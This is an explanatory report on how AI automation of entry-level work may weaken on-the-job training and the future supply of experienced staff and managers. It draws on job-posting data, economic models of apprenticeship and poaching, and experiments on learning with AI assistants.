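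The main estimate covers only the first year after ChatGPT's release, but more recent job adverts suggest the shift towards experienced staff has continued. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that senior postings were 14.7% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, while entry-level postings were 7.5% lower. However, mid-level postings have fallen about as much as entry-level ones since January 2025, and entry-level jobs still make up 46% of all postings, compared with 14% for senior ones.

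*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dallas Fed economists Dodini and Smith, estimates how much AI has reduced total job postings. It compares occupations within the same industry in Texas, using Claude conversations to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate. By the first quarter of 2025, postings had fallen by about 8% more in occupations where that share was 10 percentage points higher. National figures were similar.

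Most occupations have a much smaller share of automatable tasks, so the overall effect was modest. Dodini and Smith calculate that AI reduced online job postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. They didn't separate junior from senior jobs, but fewer than half of firms' typical postings ask for more than two years' experience, so much of the reduction was probably in jobs open to beginners.

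### Claims adjusters

Insurance claims adjusters work out how much an insurer should pay for a dented car or a flooded kitchen. Beginners usually start with small, simple claims, which are also the easiest to automate. The insurer Lemonade says automation handles about 55% of its claims, according to TechSpot.

In August 2026, economists at Indeed and the employer review site Glassdoor published a study of insurance adjusters. Rodriguez (2026), in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, reports that postings for junior adjusters had fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs overall. By the same calculation as for the ADP gap, junior adjuster postings were about 41% below where they would have been if they had fallen only as much as entry-level postings overall (0.50 ÷ 0.85 = 0.59). Senior adjuster postings were still around 80% above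 their 2017 level, while mid-level ones were only slightly above it.

The number of junior adjusters has probably fallen by much less than half, because postings swing more than employment does. Still, government figures show that the claims adjusting industry had 21% fewer employees in May 2026 than a year earlier, while employment at insurance carriers and related businesses fell by 2.5%. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of adjusters to fall by only 5% over a decade.

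The 21% drop is for an industry category that covers firms handling claims for other companies, so it leaves out the many adjusters who work directly for insurers. The firms in this category also hire extra people after hurricanes and wildfires and let them go when the claims are settled, so one quiet year could account for part of the drop.

Claims Journal (2026) reports that 98% of the comments about AI in claims adjusters' Glassdoor reviews were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. One reviewer said they often spent 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI's mistakes. People who write reviews may be angrier than their colleagues, and they rarely know why their employer stopped advertising jobs. The comments are therefore better evidence that insurers now use AI in claims work than that it has replaced anyone. Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurance employees' confidence fell by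 7 percentage points in the year to July 2026, to its lowest level on record.

Rodriguez cites a survey by the insurance broker Aon and the recruiter Jacobson Group, in which 49% of insurers planned to add staff over the next year and 11% planned to cut staff. Claims was among the three areas where they most needed people. A general decline in the insurance business therefore doesn't explain the missing adverts for junior jobs. Insurers seem to want adjusters who already know the work.

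## How junior work produces experienced staff

Most of the experienced adjusters insurers want to hire started on small, simple claims. If software handles those claims, beginners need another way to learn, and Zywave assumes there isn't a good one when it warns about future managers. Economists have worked out in some detail how trainees pay for learning on the job and how AI could disrupt that arrangement. Experiments on AI and learning have been much shorter than a career, and nobody who trained with today's tools has had time to become senior.

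### What the firm sells and what the junior learns

In many junior jobs, a novice does routine work for less than it is worth to the employer and gets training in return. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

Suppose a company is buying a chain of dental clinics, and its law firm asks a first-year lawyer to read the clinics' 300 leases. The client pays for a list of the leases that a landlord could end when the business is sold. When the lawyer takes her list to a partner, he asks only about the two clinics that make most of the profit. He ignores most of the others because landlords rarely evict a tenant who pays on time. By making the list and discussing it with him, the lawyer has learned which risks to worry about. The client didn't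 ask for that, and she probably wouldn't have found it in a textbook.

The firm can afford to teach her because of what it charges for the list. On invented figures, she bills 1,600 hours a year at $500. Her salary, benefits and office cost $350,000, and a partner who charges $1,200 an hour spends 300 hours a year checking her work and explaining it:

$800,000 billed − $350,000 employment costs − $360,000 partner's time = $90,000

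If AI reads most leases and clients refuse to pay for 400 of her hours, the firm bills $200,000 less. It then loses $110,000 a year on her, even if she learns just as much from the remaining work.

A trainee could in theory pay for her own training, but few graduates have the money, and a bank can't seize a lawyer's skills if she defaults on a loan. Trainees therefore work in exchange for training. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, calculated the best arrangement for the employer when an apprentice has no cash and can leave at any time. In this arrangement, the apprentice works for little or no pay and works harder than is efficient. Junior investment bankers may be an example. Some work 100 hours a week or more and under-report their hours to get around an 80-hour limit.

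Luis Rayo, a professor at the Kellogg School of Management, has used this kind of model to predict what happens when a regulator limits how much trainees can work. Since 2003, American rules have limited hospital residents, doctors in training, to an average of 80 hours a week. Rayo expected hospitals to respond by making residencies longer, and Kellogg Insight, the school's magazine, reports that some have.

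Some junior work teaches very little. Fudenberg and Rayo distinguish tasks that draw on what the apprentice has learned from tasks that don't. If AI takes over numbering the exhibits for a trial, the first-year lawyer loses no useful practice, but the firm loses hours it used to bill. AI can therefore make a training position unaffordable by taking over work that teaches little. If AI takes over the leases, the firm loses the income and the lawyer also loses the practice.

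### Why the critical ratio is e

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models the exchange of work for training. An expert trains a novice who has no cash to pay for it. The novice can leave at any time with what he has learned, and stays only because there is more to learn. The expert therefore teaches gradually and keeps everything the novice produces in the meantime.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, added an AI threshold, the level of knowledge a novice needs to outperform AI. Below it, AI can do the novice's work. They then defined the expertise leverage ratio:

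expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

Their main result is that a career is at least as profitable as it was before AI if this ratio is above e (about 2.718), a constant used to calculate continuous growth, such as compound interest.

A simplified version of the model shows why it turns up here. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces 100 a year, and that she and the firm both discount future money at 20% a year. If she leaves the firm today, she keeps her current output every year from now on. If she stays, she gets nothing until her training ends and then keeps 100 a year. She will stay only if

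current output ≤ 100 × e^(−0.2 × years of training left)

She will leave if she can produce more than 36.8 on her own with five years left, or more than 67 with two years left. The firm therefore teaches her no faster than these limits allow. It has no reason to teach her more slowly, because it keeps what she produces.

Her output then grows at the same rate at which the firm discounts it, so each year of training is worth the same amount to the firm at the outset:

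value of training to the firm = years of training × 100 × e^(−0.2 × years of training)

Three years of training are worth 165 to the firm, five years 184 and eight years 162. A longer training period gives the firm more years of her work, but the firm has to start her at a lower level to keep her that long. The best length is 1 divided by the discount rate, or five years here. At the best length, her starting output is 100 ÷ e, or 36.8, whatever the discount rate.

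The firm would therefore teach her enough to produce 36.8 straight away, even if AI didn't exist. An AI tool that can replace only people who produce less than 36.8 doesn't change this plan. If the tool can also replace people who produce more than that, the firm has to teach her up to the tool's level before she is useful, which leaves it less knowledge to exchange for her work.

| Situation | Expert's output | Output at the AI threshold | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
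|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | none | none | 5.0 | 184 |
| AI does simple work | 100 | 30 | 3.33 | 5.0 | 184 |
| AI does harder work | 100 | 45 | 2.22 | 4.0 | 180 |
| AI does most of the work | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 89 |
| AI does harder work and helps the expert | 130 | 45 | 2.89 | 5.0 | 239 |

At a threshold of 45, the ratio is below e and training is a year shorter, but the firm loses only about 2% of the value. Whether it stops training people depends on the cost of taking someone on. If recruiting and settling in a lawyer costs 100, the firm still hires at a threshold of 45 but not at 80. In a lecture on the model, *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) likewise said that collapse is a particular risk where onboarding is expensive.

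AI can also make the career viable again by making experts more productive. If the fully trained lawyer produces 130 with AI, the ratio rises from 2.22 to 2.89 and training lasts five years again. The training is also worth more to the firm than it was before AI, because the trainee has more reason to stay. Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

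If the ratio is below e, the guarantee no longer holds, but failure isn't certain. For example, with an expert at 130 and a threshold of 50, the ratio is 2.6, but training is still worth 239 to the firm, compared with 184 without AI.

An earlier version of the paper defined the ratio as the value a graduate produces with AI divided by what AI produces alone. Garicano's lecture and the Kellogg Insight article both use that definition. The choice of definition can change whether a career's ratio is above or below e, which is about 2.72. Suppose an expert produces 115 with AI, AI alone produces 40, and a novice who knows just enough to improve on it produces 45. The ratio is 2.88 by the old definition and 2.56 by the new one.

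The ratio is also hard to measure. A law firm knows what it bills for a senior lawyer, but that fee also reflects the firm's reputation and its clients' loyalty. Few firms sell work that AI has done alone.

A bigger problem is that learning takes no time in this version of the model. The firm could teach the novice everything on the first day and spreads the training out only so that she will stay. At the 8% discount rate in the accounting firm's calculation, training would take 12.5 years, however easy the job is. Real lawyers need years partly because they have to see many cases. If AI takes away that experience, a firm may take longer to produce experienced lawyers even if it is willing to pay for their training.

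The model is more useful for showing when a collapse of training would do the most harm. At a threshold of 80, the firm may stop training people, but each missing expert would have produced only 20 more than the AI tool, compared with 55 more at a threshold of 45. The worst case for an economy may therefore be AI that is good enough to ruin the exchange but still much worse than an experienced person. Garicano judged in September 2025 that generative AI was good at routine tasks but often lacked expert judgement. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so some occupations may have passed that point and others may only now be reaching it.

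### Who learns from whom

Garicano and Rayo study one expert and one novice. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, models a whole economy in which today's novices become the next generation's experts. Ide assumes that each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert needs several novices, so only the best experts can attract them, and those experts' methods spread from one generation to the next.

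Suppose there are 100 law partners and 100 juniors, and a partner needs five juniors to run a case. The best 20 partners hire all the juniors. AI then does one junior's share of the work on each case, so each partner needs only four. The top 20 partners now employ 80 juniors, and the remaining 20 juniors go to the partners ranked 21st to 25th, who couldn't hire any before.

Output rises immediately because 25 partners are running cases. All 100 juniors still have jobs, but a fifth of them are now learning from weaker partners. They will pass on what they learned when they become partners themselves, so growth slows. Headcounts of junior staff, such as those from ADP's payrolls, would not show this kind of harm.

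The displaced juniors would gladly pay to stay with the best partners, since it would raise their income for decades. But they have no savings, and the firm already pays them as little as it can, so all they can offer is their labour, which AI has just made less valuable.

The opposite can happen if AI also saves the partner time. A partner who can run two cases at once, each with four juniors, trains eight people instead of five, so the best methods spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful scenario better, though there is no systematic data yet on where displaced juniors go. There are anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

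The assumption that juniors learn from the people around them has better evidence. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a Fortune 500 company to compare software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away. But working beside someone is only one part of a junior job, and the research doesn't show that juniors have to be doing routine tasks to benefit from it.

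Ide's basic model assumes that all routine tasks have the same value for learning. He relaxes this assumption in an extension, because automating a task that teaches nothing could raise output without much damage to later growth. An employer would need to know which tasks teach nothing. Copying a client's name into a form clearly qualifies, but reading 300 dull leases may teach more than it seems to.

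### How large the losses could be

In a 2025 version of the paper, which used a somewhat different model, Ide roughly estimated the effect on the American economy. He assumed that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts, that output per person grows by 2% a year without AI, and that 65% of this growth comes from people learning from one another. He then supposed that AI permanently takes over a share of entry-level tasks, with the full productivity gain arriving in 2035.

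| | Cautious scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level tasks automated | 5% | 30% |
| Immediate gain in output | 0.71% | 7% |
| Loss of yearly growth | 0.05 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Year in which the gain is used up | 2050 | 2055 |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | 2.72% lower | 14.15% lower |

A country that would have grown by 2% a year instead grows by 1.95% or 1.65%. Nobody would notice the smaller difference from one year to the next, but it lasts for generations.

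If junior jobs return to their old level after 20 years, growth recovers and the lasting loss is much smaller. In the cautious scenario, output settles 0.36% below its path without AI. In the aggressive scenario, it settles only 0.01% below, because the larger immediate gain almost makes up for the knowledge that a generation failed to pick up.

These figures depend heavily on the 65%. Ide took two estimates of how much growth in rich countries comes from foreign technology, about 40% and 25%, and doubled their midpoint to get 65%, on the assumption that learning within a country matters just as much. If the true share is 50%, the loss in the aggressive scenario would be 0.20 points a year instead of 0.35. Ide also left out any effect of AI on innovation, which could easily outweigh a loss of 0.05 points. He called the exercise "neither a formal calibration nor a forecast", and it is best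 read as a demonstration that small yearly losses of knowledge can add up.

The 2025 version also considers experts who can use an AI assistant. An expert with a skill of 40 who consults an assistant with a skill of 60 performs at 60, while an expert with a skill of 80 gains nothing. The assistant makes up for part of what people failed to learn as juniors, and if knowledge transfer breaks down altogether, output settles at the AI's level instead of falling further.

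But a junior who expects to have an AI assistant later has less reason to learn now, so she is less willing to accept low pay in exchange for training. Employers then find machines more attractive and offer fewer chances to learn. In some cases, an economy that would have kept growing stagnates instead. Ide assumed that the AI's skill stays constant and that juniors can't learn from its advice. The first assumption looks wrong after the last few years, and dropping it would raise the minimum level of output. Experiments can test the second assumption.

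### Programmers who learned with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a test with 52 programmers. None of them had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

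The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. They weren't significantly faster on average, but they all finished both programs. Four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more.

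This matters to employers who, like the managers in the German experiment, expect people to review AI's work. If people learn to recognise mistakes by making them, a junior who has always had AI write the code may be a poor reviewer a few years later.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and found six patterns:

| Use of AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
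|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, who averaged roughly two thirds, so using AI didn't necessarily stop people from learning. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The 86% figure is also the average of only two people. So the study can't show that telling juniors to ask more questions would raise their scores, though it does give a reason to test the idea.

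Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though only four people had coded for three years or less. Anthropic supported the research and employs Tamkin, but it sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

Other research suggests that people can do better work with AI without improving their own skills. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved the performance reviews and welcome emails people wrote, but they did no better on the next task without it. Wiles and colleagues found that AI helped consultants with no technical background do data science, but that they could no longer do it when they lost access to the tool. Those consultants may not have wanted to become data scientists,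 but a trainee's employer is counting on her to improve.

### Where AI seems to help people learn

The customer service research that Deloitte cites is more encouraging. It covered 5,179 agents at a large software firm. Garicano credits the AI assistant with helping agents learn faster and work more productively. Unlike a supervisor, the assistant could offer advice during every conversation.

The results may differ from the programming experiment's because the work is different. A customer service agent deals with similar problems many times a day, has to decide whether to use each AI suggestion, and soon finds out whether it satisfied the customer. A programmer can paste in a finished program without reading it. If this explanation is right, employers can expect staff to learn more from AI that makes suggestions than from AI that hands over completed work. The explanation also counts against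 Ide's assumption that people can't learn from an AI's advice.

A convincing test would give AI to a random group of workers and later examine all the workers without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, published in May 2026, argues that researchers already have the means to do this. The paper also describes pilot data in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI harmed learning. The pilots were also too small to compare different kinds of users.

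In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the comparison group used AI even though they weren't supposed to, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. An employer that bans AI for first-year staff so that they learn the work properly could also struggle to enforce the ban.

### From 35 minutes to a career

A lawyer who works 1,800 hours a year for eight years accumulates 14,400 hours of work, about 25,000 times the length of the programming task. A gap on a quiz taken right after the task could disappear within a week if people look up what they missed when they next need it. It could also grow if each skill depends on an earlier one that the junior never fully learned.

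The programmers also had little reason to try to understand Trio, because Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. A junior who expected to use Trio for the next two years would probably try harder. The instruction to work fast was realistic, though, since many managers tell their staff the same.

The programming experiment tested how well people learned Trio, which is codified knowledge that anyone can read in the manual. It didn't test whether AI makes it harder to acquire tacit knowledge, such as the first-year lawyer's sense of which leases to worry about. Tacit knowledge matters most to Zywave's warning because it may be what has protected older workers in jobs exposed to AI, whose employment has kept growing.

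AI tools have also changed since the experiment. Participants had to ask GPT-4o questions in a chat window, and some spent more than ten minutes typing and thinking about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this effort helped them learn, and that people would learn even less with agents that don't need such questions. Agents now do much longer tasks alone, so juniors have fewer occasions to think about the work. But knowing how to use a particular library may matter less if the agent handles it reliably.

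### Learning to manage people

Zywave's warning is about mid-level managers, and managing people is a different skill from doing the work they do. A lawyer who knows which leases matter may be bad at telling a colleague that his work isn't good enough. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a senior is someone who knows more. In Ide's, experts also organise the work, but he assumes that a novice acquires all of an expert's skill by working for her. Shen and Tamkin tested programming. None of this research measures whether people learn to lead a team.

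People probably learn to manage partly by watching their own managers and partly by having somebody to manage. At the accounting firm that hires fifteen graduates each autumn, a third-year accountant might explain a client's books to two newcomers, notice that one is struggling, and learn that impatience makes it worse. If the firm hires five, most third-years have nobody to teach. Cutting the intake would then harm the development of existing staff, years before the missing graduates would have been ready for promotion.

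Directing AI agents may replace some of the practice people get from supervising juniors, since it involves dividing up a job, giving clear instructions and checking the results. But it offers no practice in calming a quarrel or persuading a good colleague to stay. Researchers could measure how much this gap matters by comparing first-time managers who had supervised juniors with those who had supervised only software.

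## Why employers may train too few people, and when a shortage would show

An employer may decline to pay for junior work even when it is sure that the work produces good managers, because those managers may leave for another employer. For example, a lawyer who has learned which leases to worry about can use that knowledge at any firm in the city. Economists call training "general" when it teaches skills that are worth as much to other employers as to the one that pays for it.

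### Who pays for general training

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that employers would train too few people because trained workers could leave for other employers. In Silicon Continent, Garicano calls this the Becker poaching problem, after the American economist Gary Becker, but Becker's conclusion was more optimistic.

Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, a text that first appeared in 1962, agreed that firms in a competitive market wouldn't pay for general training. If training raises a worker's output by $20,000, competing employers will bid up her pay by $20,000, and the firm that trained her gets nothing back. But Becker expected trainees to pay for the training themselves, by accepting lower wages:

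trainee's wage = what she could produce without training − cost of training

Someone who could produce $60,000 a year, but whose training takes $15,000 worth of her own and her supervisor's time, would earn $45,000 while training. She accepts because she will earn more later. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) point out in *Beyond Becker* that employers and trainees would then arrange the right amount of training, unless trainees couldn't afford to accept the low pay.

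AI makes that exception more important. At the accounting firm choosing between a trainee and an AI tool, the trainee cost $36,500 a year more. To match the tool's cost, she would have to accept $28,500 in pay and benefits instead of $65,000. That is about $14 an hour, less than the minimum wage in California and several other states. A high expertise leverage ratio would make her more willing to accept low pay now, but the firm still couldn't legally offer her that little in those states.

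### Two firms deciding whether to train

In the law firm example, AI turned the firm's annual gain of $90,000 from a first-year lawyer into an annual loss of $110,000. Over three years of training, a total gain of $270,000 became a total loss of $330,000.

Now add a second firm. Once trained, the lawyer brings in $500,000 more than her normal pay over the following years, and a rival that hasn't trained anyone can hire her away by paying her $100,000 extra. The table gives the result for each firm in thousands of dollars:

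| What the firms do | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both train and keep their own lawyer | A: 770, B: 770 | A: 170, B: 170 |
| A trains, B hires her away | A: 270, B: 400 | A: −330, B: 400 |
| B trains, A hires her away | A: 400, B: 270 | A: 400, B: −330 |
| Neither trains | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Before AI, firm A made more by training, whether or not firm B trained. It made $770,000 instead of $400,000 if B trained, and $270,000 instead of nothing if B didn't. After AI, firm A does better by not training. It makes $400,000 instead of $170,000 if B trains, and breaks even instead of losing $330,000 if B doesn't. Firm B faces the same choice, so neither trains, and each gives up the $170,000 it could have made if both had. Garicano similarly argues that firms used to tolerate poaching because juniors produced valuable work before they left.

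The table exaggerates the problem by assuming that the lawyer always leaves. If firm A could keep her by matching the $100,000, it would still gain $70,000. In Becker's perfectly competitive market, rivals would keep bidding until she received the whole $500,000. Most employers fall between these two cases, so the risk that they will train too few people depends on how easily their staff can move.

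Whether employers train enough people also depends on how many of them hire from the same pool. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's experts to a pasture that many farmers use. An employer that cuts a junior job keeps all the savings but shares the later loss of expertise with everyone who hires from that profession. Lovett presents this as a theoretical prediction, not as something already observed across a profession.

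*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that a wage cut wouldn't solve. How much juniors learn depends on how many tasks firms across the industry leave to them. A single firm ignores its own small effect on that total, and one trainee who offers to work for less can't change what the firm automates. In the paper's model, an economy where people learn a lot on the job can settle into either of two states. In one, juniors do plenty of work, become skilled managers and use AI to create new tasks for the next juniors. In the other, AI does most of the junior work and people learn little. Cheaper AI makes the first state better and the second worse.

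Firms earn about the same profits in both states, so they have little reason to push for the better one, and workers bear nearly all the loss from the worse one. Nobody can use the model to predict which of the two the United States is heading for, because nobody has measured how much learning workers lose with each automated task.

### Why many firms train people anyway

Employers often pay for general training, although Becker predicted they would not. German apprentices learn mostly general skills from a set curriculum. Acemoglu and Pischke cite a 1991 survey in which the average German firm spent almost 18,000 marks a year more on an apprentice than the apprentice produced. That figure depends heavily on the accounting. Under the most cautious assumptions, the average firm made money on its apprentices, but firms with at least 500 employees still lost about 7,500 marks on each. American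 temporary staffing agencies taught people typing and basic computing for free without requiring them to stay.

Acemoglu and Pischke explain this by the difficulty of changing jobs. Finding another employer takes time, so workers often earn less than they produce, and their employer keeps the difference. For training to be worthwhile, that difference has to grow as the worker becomes more skilled:

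| | Output | Pay | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk before training | $50,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Trained clerk, if moving is hard | $70,000 | $58,000 | $12,000 |
| Trained clerk, if rivals bid up her pay | $70,000 | $65,000 | $5,000 |

A $10,000 course pays for itself in under a year and a half in the second row and never does in the third.

Knowledge that is useful at only one firm can have the same effect. An accountant who knows tax law and why a client reorganised in 2019 is worth more to her current employer than to any other. Her tax training is worth more there too. Other employers also can't easily tell how good she is, so they may offer her less than she is worth.

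Changing jobs has recently become harder for these workers. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of large language models, job-switching has fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others. Azar and colleagues also found a fall in job-switching, using online profiles. An employer that trains a junior in one of these occupations is therefore probably less likely to lose her now than in 2021. The risk would rise again if experienced people became scarce, which is when the employer would most want to keep her.

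Even without poaching, there can be too few experienced people. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can reduce the number of experienced workers in a model with perfect labour and credit markets. If AI is only slightly cheaper than juniors, it lowers junior pay by about as much as it raises senior pay. Suppose a career pays $10,000 less at the start and $10,000 more 20 years later. At a discount rate of 3%, the later gain is worth only about $5,500 today, so some people choose other work.

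Their evidence comes from industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks had larger falls in employment, older workforces, and pay that rose more steeply with age. Industrial robots differ from chatbots, and a factory career differs from one in law. But the model is a useful reason not to treat every fall in the number of experienced workers as a mistake by employers. In the model, no policy could prevent the fall without making some workers worse off, such as existing seniors whose pay has risen.

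### When the missing managers would be noticed

Consider a firm that hires 100 juniors a year and needs 20 new managers from each intake after six years. If 12% of those remaining leave each year, the number of candidates is:

juniors hired × 0.88⁶ = juniors hired × 0.464

The firm has about 46 people to choose from. The next table shows how this changes with the size of the intake and the share who leave each year:

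| Juniors hired | 8% leave each year | 12% leave | 16% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 46 | 35 |
| 60 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| 40 | 24 | 19 | 14 |

With a 40% cut in hiring and 12% leaving, 28 candidates remain for 20 posts. The firm can still fill every post, so a headcount report would not show that its new managers are weaker. If ability follows a bell curve and the firm always picks the best, its average new manager falls from about the 82nd percentile of candidates to about the 68th.

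A 60% cut leaves about 19 candidates, one or two too few. If the firm made the cut in 2026, it would discover the shortage in 2032. By then it would have hired six small intakes, and even if it went back to hiring 100 juniors that year, they wouldn't be ready until 2038. The shortfall across the six intakes would total about nine managers.

The firm could easily fix this by cutting yearly departures to just below 11%, which would leave 20 candidates, or by hiring two managers from outside. Hiring them would cost an extra $200,000, using the $100,000 per outside manager assumed for the accounting firm, while replacing 60 trainees with AI tools would have saved about $2.2 million in the first year alone.

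The calculation so far assumes that everyone who stays is fit to manage, which is generous. If only half are, a 40% cut leaves 14 suitable people and a 60% cut leaves nine, so the firm has to hire six or 11 managers from outside for each intake. Hiring 11 would cost $1.1 million, half of what the firm saved in that first year. On these figures, a single firm can cut its intake by 60%, run short of managers and still be better off.

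This plan could fail if other firms do the same. If every accounting firm in the city cuts its intake, hiring from outside fills a vacancy at one firm but opens one at another. Competing offers would also make it harder for firms to keep their remaining juniors. If 16% leave each year, even the 40% cut leaves only 21 candidates, some of whom may not be able to manage people.

Managers hired from outside may also be worse at the job because they don't know the firm. In the model in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026), firms promote only from within when insiders are more productive for this reason. A gap in the intake then reduces the firm's value.

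Friebel and colleagues also show how a firm can swing between too few juniors and too many. In one of their simulations, AI makes seniors 73% more productive and juniors only 2% more. The settings they give imply these numbers of staff:

| Stage | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| First period with AI | 41 | 1 |
| Second period | 24 | 40 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

At first, the existing seniors can do nearly all the work, so the firm employs almost no juniors. Many seniors then leave with nobody to replace them, and the firm must hire 40 juniors at once. People who start their careers in the first period are a "lost cohort", while those who start in the second have unusually good prospects. About half the staff leave in each period, so a period probably stands for several years. The swing in hiring is larger than a careful employer would allow, because firms in the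 basic model don't plan ahead, since they can always hire seniors on the market.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, simulates a firm where junior numbers reach their lowest point in 2027 and the number of seniors falls below what the firm needs in 2032. By 2035 the firm can't do 1.5% of its tasks properly, and by 2050 it can't do 9%. The promotion example also gives 2032, but this is a coincidence, and both dates depend on assumptions. Catrinescu had to assume how fast AI picks up the knowledge of experienced staff because he had no measurement of it.

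### Will firms need as many managers?

The promotion example depends on the firm still needing 20 new managers from each intake in 2032. If each manager supervises 12 people instead of eight, the firm will need only about 13, and a 60% cut will leave enough candidates.

The model by Friebel and colleagues gives a more general version of this point. In the long run, a firm has to replace the seniors who leave with juniors who have qualified:

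juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who qualify × share of juniors who stay)

If 10% of seniors leave each year, 10% of juniors qualify and 80% of juniors stay, a firm needs 1.25 juniors per senior, or 100 juniors for 80 seniors. This ratio doesn't depend on productivity. If AI doubles everyone's output and the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs 40 seniors and 50 juniors, so it can halve its junior staff without a lasting shortage. A fall in junior hiring therefore doesn't prove that seniors will be scarce unless the need for seniors falls by less.

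Some companies are already reducing the number of managers. Meta gave its new applied AI engineering division one manager for every 50 employees. In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). That figure may overstate the trend, because a company that removed one layer in one department would count, and many respondents may work for the same large employers. Fortune (2026), which published Goldman's article, described the trend as "far from mainstream" and concentrated in technology-minded companies. Late in 2024, Gartner predicted that a fifth of organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle management posts by the end of 2026, which now looks far too high (Gartner's prediction is cited in Meyer, 2026, *How AI-Native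 Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function*).

AI also isn't the only reason for these cuts. Managers have had more people reporting to them since 2019, before the current tools existed. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) suggested that employers were mainly saving money, partly to pay for AI, and that small companies often didn't replace managers who left. A company that has learned to run with fewer managers may not restore those jobs, whatever its reason for cutting them.

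The stronger argument is about what AI will be able to do by 2032. Middle managers spend much of their week collecting updates, passing on instructions and noticing when two reports disagree, and AI agents can do a good deal of this. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who defends middle managers in *AI agents need middle managers too* (2026), accepts that jobs built around moving and reconciling information will have to change. Paul Cheek goes further. In a book described in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, he argues that companies lose ground to competitors when they keep people involved in decisions that AI can make more efficiently. The fall in mid-level job postings on Indeed is broadly consistent with these views.

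If Cheek is right, an employer that trains many recruits today may be preparing them for jobs that won't exist. In Catrinescu's simulations, the number of seniors halves between 2034 and 2039 if AI agents are very capable, but not until 2051 under the main assumptions.

The case for experienced people is largely that they can check AI's work. Lovett, too, warns that fewer people may learn to do this if AI takes over junior work. The skill may also fade without practice. Catrinescu cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before an AI detection tool came into routine use, and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients, but the drop is large.

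Managers seem to have more to do since AI arrived, at least in consulting. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* draws on interviews at consulting firms, where juniors moved up to more interesting work and managers had to oversee the AI's results on top of their existing duties. This could be a passing stage while people learn the tools. Managers may also slow AI adoption. In an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* found that watching a video about AI displacing workers made managers much less willing to adopt or recommend AI. Their reluctance could keep middle management in place longer, whether or not companies need it.

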